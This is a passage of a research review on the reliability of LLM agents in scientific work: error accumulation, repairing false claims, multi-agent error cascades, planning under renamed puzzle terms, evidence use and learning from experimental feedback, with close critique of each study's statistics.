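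The reasoning models of 2025 could already do this task for many steps. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions each model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900. These rates are for looking up and adding small numbers, and we should not expect the same rates for choosing a catalyst.

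Later studies have run similar tests, but not exact repeats. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) asked Qwen3 models of the same sizes to keep a written counter that increased by one at each step. The counter stayed correct where the running sum had failed, presumably because adding one is easier than looking up a number and adding it. Inserting blocks of other text into the prompt reduced accuracy much more for the counter than for the work within each step. The models were therefore weakest at carrying a value from one step to the next, which fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that their models were nearly perfect at lookup and addition when they did not have to keep a total.

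Recent models still lose accuracy on long tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for simulated 3D worlds. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 (in the Claude Code scaffold) scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it ran in a different scaffold, Codex CLI. These results don't show whether the models were reacting to their own errors or just had more chances to fail.

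How much self-conditioning matters in ordinary agent work is uncertain. Sinha and colleagues read labelled failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% to 48% looked like self-conditioning, for example an agent that kept rewording the same useless search. But an agent can repeat itself for other reasons, and we can't tell whether self-conditioning was the cause without a second run from a corrected history.

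### Correcting a false claim and resuming the run

Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Cascade*, tried that kind of second run on a scientific agent. Their agent, built on the model Intern-S1-Pro, answered 346 multiple-choice questions about proteins and got 141 wrong. For each wrong answer, a second agent listed the claims in the trace and checked them against papers and web pages. A third agent replaced one or more false claims with corrections, left everything before the edit unchanged, and let the original agent continue from there. If the answer changed from wrong to right, Feng and colleagues counted the replaced claims as the root cause.

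Feng and colleagues conclude that fact errors are the hardest failures to repair because later steps build on the false premise. They repaired 65 of the 141 failures overall (46.1%), but only 13 of the 36 fact errors (36.1%). The largest group was mapping errors, in which the agent had found the right evidence but connected it to the wrong answer, and they repaired 33 of those 68 (48.5%). They also repaired 12 of the 29 runs in which the agent had got stuck calling tools.

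That conclusion is plausible, but the numbers hardly support it. The gap between 48.5% and 36.1% is 12.4 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.485 × 0.515/68 + 0.361 × 0.639/36) ≈ 0.10

or 10 points. The gap is therefore only about 1.2 standard errors, and a 95% interval runs from roughly −7 to +32 points. Two groups with the same true repair rate would often differ by this much.

The corrections may also have given away answers. Feng and colleagues guarded against this by forbidding the rewriting agent to name an option or state a conclusion. But the instructions also require the new text to admit that the earlier inference was unsupported, give the corrected understanding and invite a fresh look at the choices. One example rewrite in the instructions states that the cited paper reports 3D reconstructions, and that the agent should "pick the one that describes that reconstruction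 workflow". This names no option but leaves the agent little to work out. Comparing the choices again is also what a mapping error calls for, so the edit itself could explain why those errors were easier to repair.

Some repairs could also be due to luck, because if an edit failed, the system tried other claims until the answer came out right or it had used up its attempts. If any restart had a 15% chance of ending in the right answer, whatever the edit, four attempts would "repair" 1 − 0.85⁴ = 48% of failures. Those figures are invented, but they show how easily retries could produce a rate like the one observed. Freezing the text before the edit does not rule this out, because the variation comes afterwards. A proper control would use the same number of restarts with no correction, or with a rewrite that only tells the agent to think again. Feng and colleagues report neither, and they give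 no error bars.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, used such a control with a Qwen3-14B agent doing simulated household tasks. They showed the agent an outdated description of its surroundings and later split the run into two copies from the same state. In one copy, the scaffold checked the surroundings again and gave the agent the current description, while the other copy continued as before. In one comparison, checking again rescued ten tasks that would otherwise have failed. When the scaffold made the same query but hid the result from the agent, eight of the ten were still rescued, so most of these rescues did not depend on the correct information. Just asking the agent to replan had little net effect (1.5 percentage points), so an interruption does not always help.

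Repairs can also do harm. Across 106 tasks, the fresh look rescued 17 runs that had received outdated information but spoiled 10 others. In runs where the information had been correct all along, it rescued 2 and spoiled 6. Feng and colleagues edited only failed runs, so they could not have seen any harm. In the recovery formula, a check that interrupts runs that are going well raises *e* as well as *r*. Xiao and colleagues trained a small program to trigger the fresh look only when the predicted benefit outweighed the risk. On new tasks, it raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, rescuing 11 runs and spoiling 2, and it left alone every run that had correct information.

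The experiment on protein questions therefore shows that editing a false claim and restarting can change the outcome of many failed runs. The 46.1% figure probably overestimates how many failures the false claims caused, because the hints and the retries both raise it.

Feng and colleagues also found that the false claims clustered by topic. Nearly half of the 248 misunderstood concepts concerned enzymes and catalysis, while many rarer topics contributed fewer than five each. If enzymes also dominate the questions, as they may in a set about proteins, this is little evidence of a special weakness in the model. Errors on the rare topics were almost never repairable, but that is weak evidence with so few cases per topic. The paper's audit score nevertheless gives extra weight to errors on well-connected concepts.

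### Errors passed between agents

Some research systems divide the work among agents, so one agent's report becomes part of another's prompt. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on topics such as DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. They split the answers into single claims and gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, based on its similarity to reference facts and on a language model's judgement.

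In the three-agent chains the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. A breakdown by claim helps to explain how both could happen:

| What the next agent did | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a false claim | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Weakened it | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Kept it | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Made it worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
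| Deleted a claim | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Spoiled or needlessly removed a true claim | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Changed its meaning | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Errors grew in a small minority of cases, and outright correction was the most common result. Deleting claims also lowers the hallucination score, but it leaves the reader with less information, and the agents sometimes deleted true claims too. A chain's output can therefore look more reliable partly because it contains fewer claims.

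Some of the improvement may come from which model is last and not from the handovers. GPT-5.3's average score matches the average for first agents to six decimal places, and LLaMA-3-70B's matches the average for third agents, so the main chains evidently always started with GPT-5.3 and, if they had three agents, ended with LLaMA-3-70B. A separate comparison of orders supports an effect of the last model, since the final score was 0.263 or 0.271 with LLaMA-3-70B last, but 0.326 or 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. Even the higher scores are below the 0.418 that GPT-5.3 averaged as the first agent, so the chain probably does reduce false claims, though by less than the headline result suggests.

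Jamshidi and colleagues also list chains of five and seven agents and chains with deliberately planted errors in their set-up, but give no results for them. Those chains would be closer to the case of the wrong activation energy, where one agent's number goes directly into another's calculation. The agents in the tested chains only rewrote one another's text and received no new evidence. A single model with retrieval scored 0.815 for factual accuracy, higher than the three-agent chain, but its hallucination score was also higher, at 0.352.

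## By what rules of thumb do agents plan, and where do these fail?

A run can also fail because the agent chooses its steps badly, even if every statement in it is true. A conventional planning program searches systematically through possible sequences of actions, whereas a language model tends to write the step that usually comes next in similar tasks. This works well as long as the task resembles those in its training texts. Researchers first tested this with puzzles, because puzzles are easy to disguise and a program can check the solutions.

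### Puzzles under other names

In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in planning research, a robot hand moves one block at a time until the blocks form the required stacks. Replacing "block" and "pick up" with other words does not change the puzzle, so a planning program solves it just as well. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that Drew McDermott introduced such disguised puzzles to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs did not depend on any particular subject.

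GPT-4 did depend on the names. In the same 2023 study, it solved 210 of 600 Blocksworld tasks with the usual names, one with misleading names and none with random strings. *PlanBench* (2022), the benchmark behind many of these tests, reports slightly higher figures for GPT-4, with 26 of 600 solved with misleading names and 12 with random ones. The model probably relied more on ordinary English, in which "holding" something tends to follow "picking it up", than on the stated rules.

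OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did much better. It solved 97.8% of the same 600 tasks with the usual names, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random ones, according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024).

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on much harder puzzles, some with hundreds of blocks. They wrote 360 new tasks of eight types, then made a second version with every name replaced by a random string. They gave the models no tools and compared them with Scorpion Maidu, a planning program that won one track of the 2023 competition.

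| | Solved with usual names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro may have seen similar puzzles in training, but recognising them explains little of its success. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight types despite the random names. After renaming, it solved seven fewer tasks in those four types (from 104 to 97) and seven fewer in the four it never recognised (from 141 to 134). Its reasoning was also much longer with the random names.

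Other models are still easy to confuse by renaming the terms in a planning task. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested a language model on Blocksworld tasks, renaming more and more of the terms without changing the solutions. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0% because the model wrote more malformed or impossible actions. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026) trained a separate model to pick the most confusing names, and planning success fell by over 70% even for some strong reasoning models.

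A model can also be good at one part of planning and bad at another. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 1,040 planning questions to open-weight models with up to 27 billion weights. Two separate abilities explained the pattern of right and wrong answers best. One covers single steps: whether an action is possible now, and what it would change. The other covers the whole space of possibilities: which situations the planner can ever reach, and what has to happen on every route to the goal. In their statistical model, the chance of a correct answer is a product,

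P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, *b*₁ and *b*₂ measure how much of each the question demands, and σ turns a difference into a probability. If the factors are 0.9 and 0.3, the chance is 27%, and raising the first factor to 0.99 brings it only to 30%.

Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly changed the second. A scaffold that made the models keep files of visited states and dead ends did not help seven of the eight models that could use it. In the catalyst search, an agent with three runs left needs the second ability to recognize that it can no longer test molybdenum nitride at eight more temperatures.

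In all these puzzles, the agent gets the full rules at the start, whereas an experimenter has to work them out from results. A good plan for experiments therefore also depends on how the agent uses its evidence.

### What agents do with evidence

Ríos-García and colleagues examined this in more than 25,000 runs, combining three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B) with two simple scaffolds. In the first, ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as one stream of text. The second uses the structured tool calls that the model's interface provides.

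The runs covered eight scientific domains. Four mostly require following a known procedure: molecular simulation, building catalyst surfaces, training a program to predict material properties, and operating an atomic force microscope. Three require forming and testing hypotheses: identifying the ions in a solution, a molecule from its spectra, and the resistors in a hidden circuit. Planning a chemical synthesis falls in between. Agents did well on the guided versions of the procedural tasks and worse on open-ended problems. With ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.60 at identifying ions when there were three to five candidates and 0.28 when there were 15 or more.

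To study the reasoning itself, Ríos-García and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn a sample of ReAct traces into graphs. In the first pass, the model labelled parts of the trace as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement (an interpretation of a result) or a commitment (settling on an answer without enough support). In the second, it drew arrows from a hypothesis to the test that addresses it, from a test to its result, from a result to any judgement or hypothesis it informs, and from a hypothesis to its revised version (an update).

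Faulty reasoning then appears as a missing arrow in the graph. If the catalyst agent measures a yield for copper at 500 kelvin and never uses it, the graph contains evidence that informs nothing, which is called evidence non-uptake. If the agent writes that water is poisoning the platinum and never checks, the graph contains a hypothesis without a test, which is called an untested claim.

| Pattern in the trace | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
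|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence non-uptake | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No belief update | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revision after a refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |

The rates for individual models are less certain than the overall rates because the text of the same appendix gives different numbers, including 88% non-uptake for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

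In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 requested possible structures for an unknown molecule and received 20, including the correct one, but then guessed structures one by one without consulting the list. In another run, it simulated the spectrum of its favoured molecule and saw a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three. It wrote that the molecule must be wrong, but later submitted it as the final answer. GPT-4o mistook a directory for a file while setting up a simulation, blamed the resulting crash on the heating rate, and never went back to the original mistake.

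The 68% is harder to interpret than these cases. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains that a trace counts if the agent ignored evidence at least once, so longer traces are more likely to count. If an agent used 95% of its results and each trace contained 22 results, 1 − 0.95²² = 68% of traces would have at least one unused result. Trace length could help explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most successful of the three models, has the highest rate, since it also made the most tool calls.

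Much of the unused evidence may also have been unimportant, because the labelling rules treat every tool reply as evidence, even a confirmation that a file was saved. Agents failed to use evidence most often in the procedural domains (82%), where they performed best, and least often in the hypothesis-driven ones (60%). An agent following a fixed procedure has little need to interpret each reply, but it does need to in the hypothesis-driven domains. The 60% rate there is therefore more worrying, as is the 63% rate of untested claims.

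The labelling may also exaggerate how often agents leave results unused. The instructions said to leave out an arrow when in doubt, and a missing arrow makes a result look unused. Three experts reviewed the labels of 25 traces and agreed with the model's labelling on 95.7% of items. But they seem to have judged mainly the labels and arrows the model had included, so their review is a weaker check on any it missed.

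The other two rates depend on what happened in the run. An agent has no reason to revise a first hypothesis that is right, and it can't revise its beliefs after a contradiction if it never meets one. So the 26% does not mean that agents ignored three out of four refutations. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's traces, revision after a refutation (41%) was more common than an unrepaired contradiction (23%), although a single trace can contain both.

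### How much a scaffold or a good start can change

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute these habits to the base model. Their main statistical support is the split mentioned earlier, 41.4% of the explained variation in success for reasoning ability against 1.5% for the scaffold. To measure reasoning ability, they wrote 20 to 25 reasoning questions for each domain and put them to each model without any scaffold. They then estimated an ability θ from

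P(correct) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

where *b* is the difficulty of a question and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. They estimated a second score from questions about factual knowledge. The 41.4% belongs to the reasoning score alone, and the two scores together account for 45.2%. Another 30.1% depends on the domain and on how open the task is.

These shares would change with a different selection of models and scaffolds. The three models differed greatly in ability and the two scaffolds were both simple, so ability could explain much more of the variation than the scaffold could. Neither scaffold had a separate planner, a managed memory or a second agent to check the work. An average can also hide large effects in particular cases. When building catalyst surfaces, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0 with ReAct and 1.00 with structured tool calls. The model often produced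 malformed output, which may explain the gap.

In a more direct test, Ríos-García and colleagues started agents partway through earlier runs, some successful and some failed. They placed either the first one or two steps of a run, or all but the last one or two, in the agent's history as if the agent had taken them. The scaffold executed the old tool calls again so that the results matched the current state of the environment.

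In procedural tasks, giving agents one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise their success rate. In ion identification, structure elucidation and synthesis planning, early steps did not help, and agents improved only when they received nearly the whole successful run, by which point the answer may be close to obvious. The failure of early steps to help suggests that agents could not continue a good line of inquiry that someone else had begun. When agents received nearly complete failed runs, success fell to 12% or less in ion identification and structure elucidation but stayed at 40% or more in property prediction. The drop resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in running sums, but a nearly complete failed run also leaves the agent few steps in which to recover.

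The same experiment measured consistency as the chance that all of *k* independent attempts at a task succeed. In ion identification and structure elucidation, this chance was below 5% by four to six attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance is *p*ᵏ, and the observed fall corresponds to a *p* between 0.47 and 0.61. Any agent that succeeds about half the time would show this fall, so the fall is not evidence of a further weakness. Task selection also contributed, since the team took the old traces from tasks that agents solved 20% to 80% of the time. Low consistency still matters to a researcher who doesn't know the answer. With the same *p*, at least one of four attempts succeeds more than 90% of the time, but the researcher can't tell which attempt to believe.

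### Choosing an experiment that separates hypotheses

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) isolates one part of planning, the choice of the next experiment. It uses 200 simulated reactions in which a catalyst turns a substrate (the starting material) into a product. Each reaction follows one of 20 mechanisms (short lists of reaction steps), and the agent has five experiments to help identify which one. For each experiment, the agent chooses the starting concentrations of substrate, catalyst and product. A program then simulates the reaction, adds measurement noise and fits all 20 mechanisms to the data collected so far.

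The agent receives only the quality of each fit, as a negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower for a better fit. Kuroki and colleagues convert these numbers into probabilities and measure the remaining uncertainty by the entropy *H*:

*p*ᵢ = exp(−NLLᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−NLLⱼ)

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

If all 20 mechanisms fit equally well, *H* is ln 20, or about 3.0. If two fit equally well and the others much worse, *H* is ln 2, or about 0.69. A run counts as correct if the true mechanism has the lowest NLL after the fifth experiment, whatever the agent believes. Because the fitting program interprets the results, the accuracy score measures how useful the agent's experiments were.

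The team compared ten models with two standard methods. Latin hypercube sampling fixes five widely spread experiments in advance, so the results don't affect which experiments are run. Bayesian optimisation, described earlier for the catalyst search, here predicts the entropy after each possible experiment and picks one with a low predicted value.

| Method | Correct after five experiments |
|---|---|
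| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47.0% |
| Latin hypercube sampling | 46.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 43.5% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 42.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% |

The tenth model, Mistral Large 3, came close to Bayesian optimisation. With 200 reactions, the difference between two of these percentages has a standard error of about 5 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 14.5 points over Latin hypercube sampling is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but Claude Opus 4.7's lead of 5.5 points could easily be.

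An agent could also do well by following a crude rule of thumb, such as spreading its experiments out or always trying extreme conditions. To test for spreading, Kuroki and colleagues divided the possible conditions into 18 boxes and calculated how evenly an agent's experiments filled them, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.49, lower than Latin hypercube sampling, which they take as evidence that it wasn't merely spreading its experiments out. This evidence is weak because five experiments in five different boxes score only ln 5/ln 18 = 0.56, and five experiments in four boxes score 0.46, so Gemini 3.1 Pro still spread its experiments widely. A low score wouldn't prove good planning either, since an agent that keeps choosing options close to those already in its prompt (context-stickiness) would also get one.

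An experiment counts as corner-seeking if the substrate and catalyst concentrations are both within 15% of either end of their ranges, on a logarithmic scale. Random choices would meet this test 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Gemini 3.1 Pro's experiments met it 26% of the time, so the model clearly favoured extremes. But some extreme conditions are informative. A reference program that simulated all the mechanisms and picked the experiment with the largest expected drop in entropy chose corner experiments 25% of the time, and it was more accurate than any of the language models.

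The best agents most likely beat both standard methods because they knew some chemistry. Latin hypercube sampling uses no information about the reaction, and Bayesian optimisation uses only how past conditions affected the entropy. The agents could read the 20 mechanisms and look for conditions under which those mechanisms would behave differently. When Kuroki and colleagues hid the mechanisms and left only the labels M1 to M20, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 44.0%, about the level of the standard methods. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy hardly changed (61.0% to 60.5%). It may have relied on general knowledge of reaction kinetics or on patterns in the NLLs, so its success does not show that it was reasoning from the mechanisms.

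To find out where weaker models went wrong, two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, graded 1,200 reasoning texts on four steps, from 0 to 2:

1. Belief update: does the agent name the mechanisms that the latest NLLs favour?
2. Hypothesis discrimination: does it identify how those mechanisms differ?
3. Experiment design: does its next experiment test that difference?
4. Prediction: does it state what each mechanism would produce?

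Nearly every model did well on the first step, and most did well on the second. They differed more in design and prediction. Models that scored higher on design were also more accurate (rank correlation 0.92), as were models that scored higher on prediction (0.74). Two chemists graded 60 of the texts, and their rankings of the models on prediction closely matched those made by language models. On design, one chemist agreed well with the language models and the other only moderately, so the evidence that models are weak at design is less firm.

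In one of the reactions, the NLLs left M6, M7 and M8 as the main candidates. Under M7, the catalyst has to hold two substrate molecules before it releases a product. Under M6 and M8, the catalyst first changes into an active form and then needs only one substrate molecule at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed running the reaction at low concentrations, with substrate and catalyst both at 0.15. It predicted that the reaction would stall or slow sharply under M7 but continue under M6 and M8.

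The prediction makes chemical sense whether the substrate binds tightly or weakly. If it binds tightly, most substrate molecules attach to separate catalyst molecules, because there are equal numbers of both, and few are left to bind second. If the equilibrium constant for the first binding is 100, then considering only that binding, the concentration *y* of free substrate satisfies 100*y*² + *y* − 0.15 = 0. This gives *y* = 0.034, so 23% of the substrate stays free. If the substrate binds weakly, most of it stays free, but the rate under M7 depends on the square of its concentration. A tenfold cut in substrate then slows the reaction about a hundredfold under M7, but only about tenfold under M6 and M8.

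Mistral Large 3 had nearly the same candidate mechanisms for this reaction. It correctly wrote that the catalyst's activation is permanent under M6 and reversible under M8, but then proposed adding product to see whether the catalyst would "reset". Product takes no part in the activation step, so the experiment barely tests whether activation is reversible. The model also gave no specific prediction for either mechanism.

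If models merely forget to make this connection, better instructions should help. Kuroki and colleagues rewrote the prompt to spell out all four steps and retested nine models. Prediction scores rose for all nine, while design scores changed less and in both directions. Changes in accuracy ranged from −5.5 to +4.5 percentage points, and every 95% interval included zero. Seven of the nine changes were negative, so there is no hint of a benefit, but the intervals are wide (Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs from −12.0 to +3.5 points). The models wrote better predictions with the new prompt, but their choice of experiments did not measurably improve. The graders saw only the text, so a convincing explanation could earn full marks even if the experiment revealed little.

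### How far the two studies conflict

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents routinely ignore evidence and that the structure of their reasoning is similar across models. In Kuroki and colleagues' test, nearly all the models kept track of the evidence but differed widely in how well they used it to choose experiments.

Differences in task and measure explain the disagreement about evidence better than newer models do, since GPT-4o was tested in both studies. It left evidence unused in about three quarters of its traces in Ríos-García and colleagues' study, yet scored well on belief update in Kuroki and colleagues' study. Kuroki and colleagues' agents received one list of 20 numbers per round, from a program that had already evaluated the data, and were prompted to keep considering every plausible mechanism. The graders then checked whether the agent had named the mechanisms with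 the lowest numbers. Ríos-García and colleagues' agents had to notice for themselves which of many tool replies mattered, and a single unused reply was enough for a trace to be counted as leaving evidence unused.

Model choice matters more for the quality of the experiments. GPT-4o did no better than the standard methods, but Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly beat them. Release date alone does not explain the difference, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored higher than the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Ríos-García and colleagues' claim that models reason alike is also too strong, since in their own data Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a belief after a refutation about three times as often as GPT-OSS-120B.

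The studies agree more about how agents move from a hypothesis to a test. Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents left some hypotheses untested, and Kuroki and colleagues found that agents ran tests that did not distinguish between their hypotheses. More guidance helped little in either study. Giving agents the early steps of a successful run did not make them succeed at open-ended tasks, and explicit instructions did not measurably raise accuracy.

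Neither study shows how the strongest recent models handle evidence when they have to decide which results matter. Science News describes the performance of reasoning models on Ríos-García and colleagues' tasks as an open question. The results for GPT-OSS-120B, which writes out reasoning before it answers, are not good evidence that reasoning models use their results better. It had by far the lowest rate of evidence non-uptake, at 35%, but 41% of its traces contained malformed output, and it left more claims untested than the other two models.

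## Do agents learn from their own results?

A trace shows whether an agent mentioned a result, but the agent may have run the same next experiment without it. To find out whether results affect choices, researchers have to change what the agent sees. Since 2025 they have shuffled the results, hidden them, moved them from one option to another and removed the whole record from the prompt. One group concluded that agents ignore their results, while another concluded that agents react to them too strongly.

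### Shuffled results

The dispute began with an agent that chooses which genes biologists should switch off to produce a given effect in a cell. *BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reported that the agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, picked relevant genes 21% better on average than Bayesian optimisation. The agent might have been learning from the results of each round, which its scaffold adds to the prompt, or it might have been listing genes that papers already connect with the effect.

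Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) designed a test to separate the two in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*. Their agent picked 128 genes in each of five rounds from a pool of more than 18,000, and the outcomes came from a table of past laboratory measurements. A gene counted as a hit if its measurement passed a threshold. In a second version, the researchers gave each tested gene the measured value and hit label of another tested gene. The prompt then contained the same genes and the same spread of outcomes, but the outcomes carried no information about the genes.

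| Dataset | Hits with true outcomes | Hits with shuffled outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| IFNG | 78.8 | 79.4 |
| Carnevale | 43.8 | 42.0 |
| Sanchez | 31.6 | 33.8 |
| Sanchez Down | 51.8 | 57.6 |

These figures are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which averaged 53.1 hits with true outcomes and 54.1 with shuffled ones. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2, also found slightly more hits on average with shuffled outcomes. The agents did know something about the genes. On IL2, which concerns an immune signalling protein, 654 genes were hits, so 640 random picks would have included about 23. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more than twice as many with both true and shuffled outcomes.

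Gupta and colleagues concluded that the agents show "no sensitivity to experimental feedback". The experiment supports a narrower claim, that true outcomes didn't help these agents find more hits. An agent could choose different genes in response to every outcome and still gain nothing if the new genes were no better. The table reports only hits, so it doesn't show whether the agents changed their choices. It also gives averages of only five runs, without error bars, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

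The same study reports that standard statistical methods consistently beat the agents, but its results only partly support this. A Gaussian process found 147.8 hits on IL2, far more than any agent, but it found fewer than the Llama 3.1 agent on IFNG, Carnevale and Sanchez Down (23 against 44 on IFNG, for example). Linear UCB, a simpler method, did better than the Gaussian process on those three datasets, but it still fell slightly short of the Llama agent on Sanchez Down, with 42 hits against 43.6. Gupta and colleagues compared the statistical methods only with agents running on small open models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more hits than either method on three of the five datasets. An agent with a good enough prior can therefore beat a method that learns during the search, even if the agent itself learns nothing. Gupta and colleagues also proposed a hybrid, LLMNN, in which the language model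 only suggests where to start looking.

### Newer models and hidden results

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, repeated the shuffling on another task. Their agents tested 1,000 of about 8,000 genes over ten rounds, looking for hits, which were genes that altered a chosen feature in microscope images of cells. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 29.3 hits with true outcomes, 18.4 with shuffled outcomes and 20.4 with no outcomes, compared with 11.0 for random choice. The slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 21.8 hits with true outcomes and 20.1 with none, a difference that could be chance.

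Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trouble acting on whatever it learned. In the feedback runs, 45.3% of the genes it proposed were real but missing from the experiment's library, so the scaffold replaced them with random ones. The share was 9.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wainrib and colleagues do not attribute all of the newer model's improvement to proposing fewer missing genes, because an upgrade changes many abilities at once.

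Part of the learning also came from the scaffold, which listed the most common opening letters in the names of successful genes after each round. Related genes often share those letters, so a model could follow the list without studying the outcomes. True outcomes helped most where hits came in gene families. They raised the number of hits from 17.0 to 43.1 on one image feature, but only from 12.8 to 14.3 on another.

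*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, September 2026) tested agents on 20 past gene-editing screens that covered many kinds of biological effect. It hid the outcomes from the agents instead of shuffling them. The score is an enrichment factor, the number of hits an agent finds divided by the number expected from random choice. Without outcomes, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 4.71 to 4.38 and GLM-5.1's from 4.00 to 3.65. Hiding outcomes lowered scores consistently, but the models kept more than 90% of their performance.

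Seeing true outcomes therefore raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's hits by 44% in one study, but raised the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 by less than 10% in the other. The list of opening letters may explain some of the gap. The strength of the priors probably matters too, because an agent that can already guess many of the hits gains less from learning which guesses were right. Without outcomes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found about 1.9 times as many hits as random choice, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.4 times as many.

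### Scores moved to other experiments

Counting hits at the end of a run cannot show which decisions a result affected. *Prior or Feedback?* (Chan and Mora Jimenez, 2026) examines individual decisions. Its agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, had 20 trials to find good settings for retraining a neural network that predicts how waves and fluids move. In each trial, the agent chose values for twelve settings and then saw the resulting prediction error.

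Chan and Mora Jimenez went back to saved points in 18 runs and swapped the error scores among the settings that the agent had already tried. They asked the model for its next proposal and measured how far it was from the one in the original run:

distance = (sum of differences in 8 numerical settings + number of changed choices among 4 others) / 12

Chan and Mora Jimenez first rescaled the numerical settings to run from 0 to 1, so changing one of the four non-numerical settings, such as the type of learning schedule, gives a distance of 1/12, or 0.083. Because a model can also give different answers to the same prompt, they rewrote each score without changing its value as a control, for example 0.0129 as 1.29e-2.

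Swapping the scores moved the next proposal 0.085 further than the control did, or about one changed setting. The effect was positive in all 18 runs. These runs covered six tasks, and if a positive or negative effect were equally likely in each task, the chance of six positive results would be 1/64. The effect also varied by setting. Swapping the scores changed the number of steps the network was trained to predict in 49.6% of proposals, compared with 14.4% when the model answered the same prompt again, but hardly affected the choice of optimiser.

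This is clear evidence that the agent responds to its results at least somewhat, for at least one model and one kind of task. It does not show that the agent responds well. A simple rule like "copy the best settings so far and change one thing" would also pass the test, because swapping the scores changes which settings look best. The agent's final performance does not show that it responds well either. It beat random search in all 36 comparisons, but its first proposal, made before any feedback, was typically already better than 91.7% of random ones.

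### One recommendation or six rounds of feedback

An agent may use its results and still gain little from seeing them repeatedly. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (Zeng and Luo, 2026) let Claude Opus 5 edit a separate program that predicted how mutations affect a protein, as well as the rule for choosing which mutations to measure next. Each of 36 protein datasets started with 96 measurements and gained 96 more in each of six rounds. In one version, the model received a report and suggested changes every round. In another, it made a single recommendation in the first round, and the program kept retraining on new measurements by itself.

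Repeated feedback brought no detectable gain. Zeng and Luo scored the predictions by their rank correlation with the true values, converted to Fisher's *z*, which makes correlations easier to average. The version with repeated feedback scored 0.011 lower on this scale (95% interval −0.028 to +0.007). Its ordinary correlation was about 0.53, against 0.54 for the other version. The two versions identified the best mutations about equally well, with scores of 0.391 and 0.390.

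Zeng and Luo add that they have not shown the two versions to be equivalent. For their main comparison, they had chosen to treat differences in *z* of up to 0.02 as negligible. The interval for repeated feedback extends beyond that limit, but only on the side where repeated feedback does harm. The null result is still fairly informative, because a benefit of more than 0.007 looks unlikely on these tasks.

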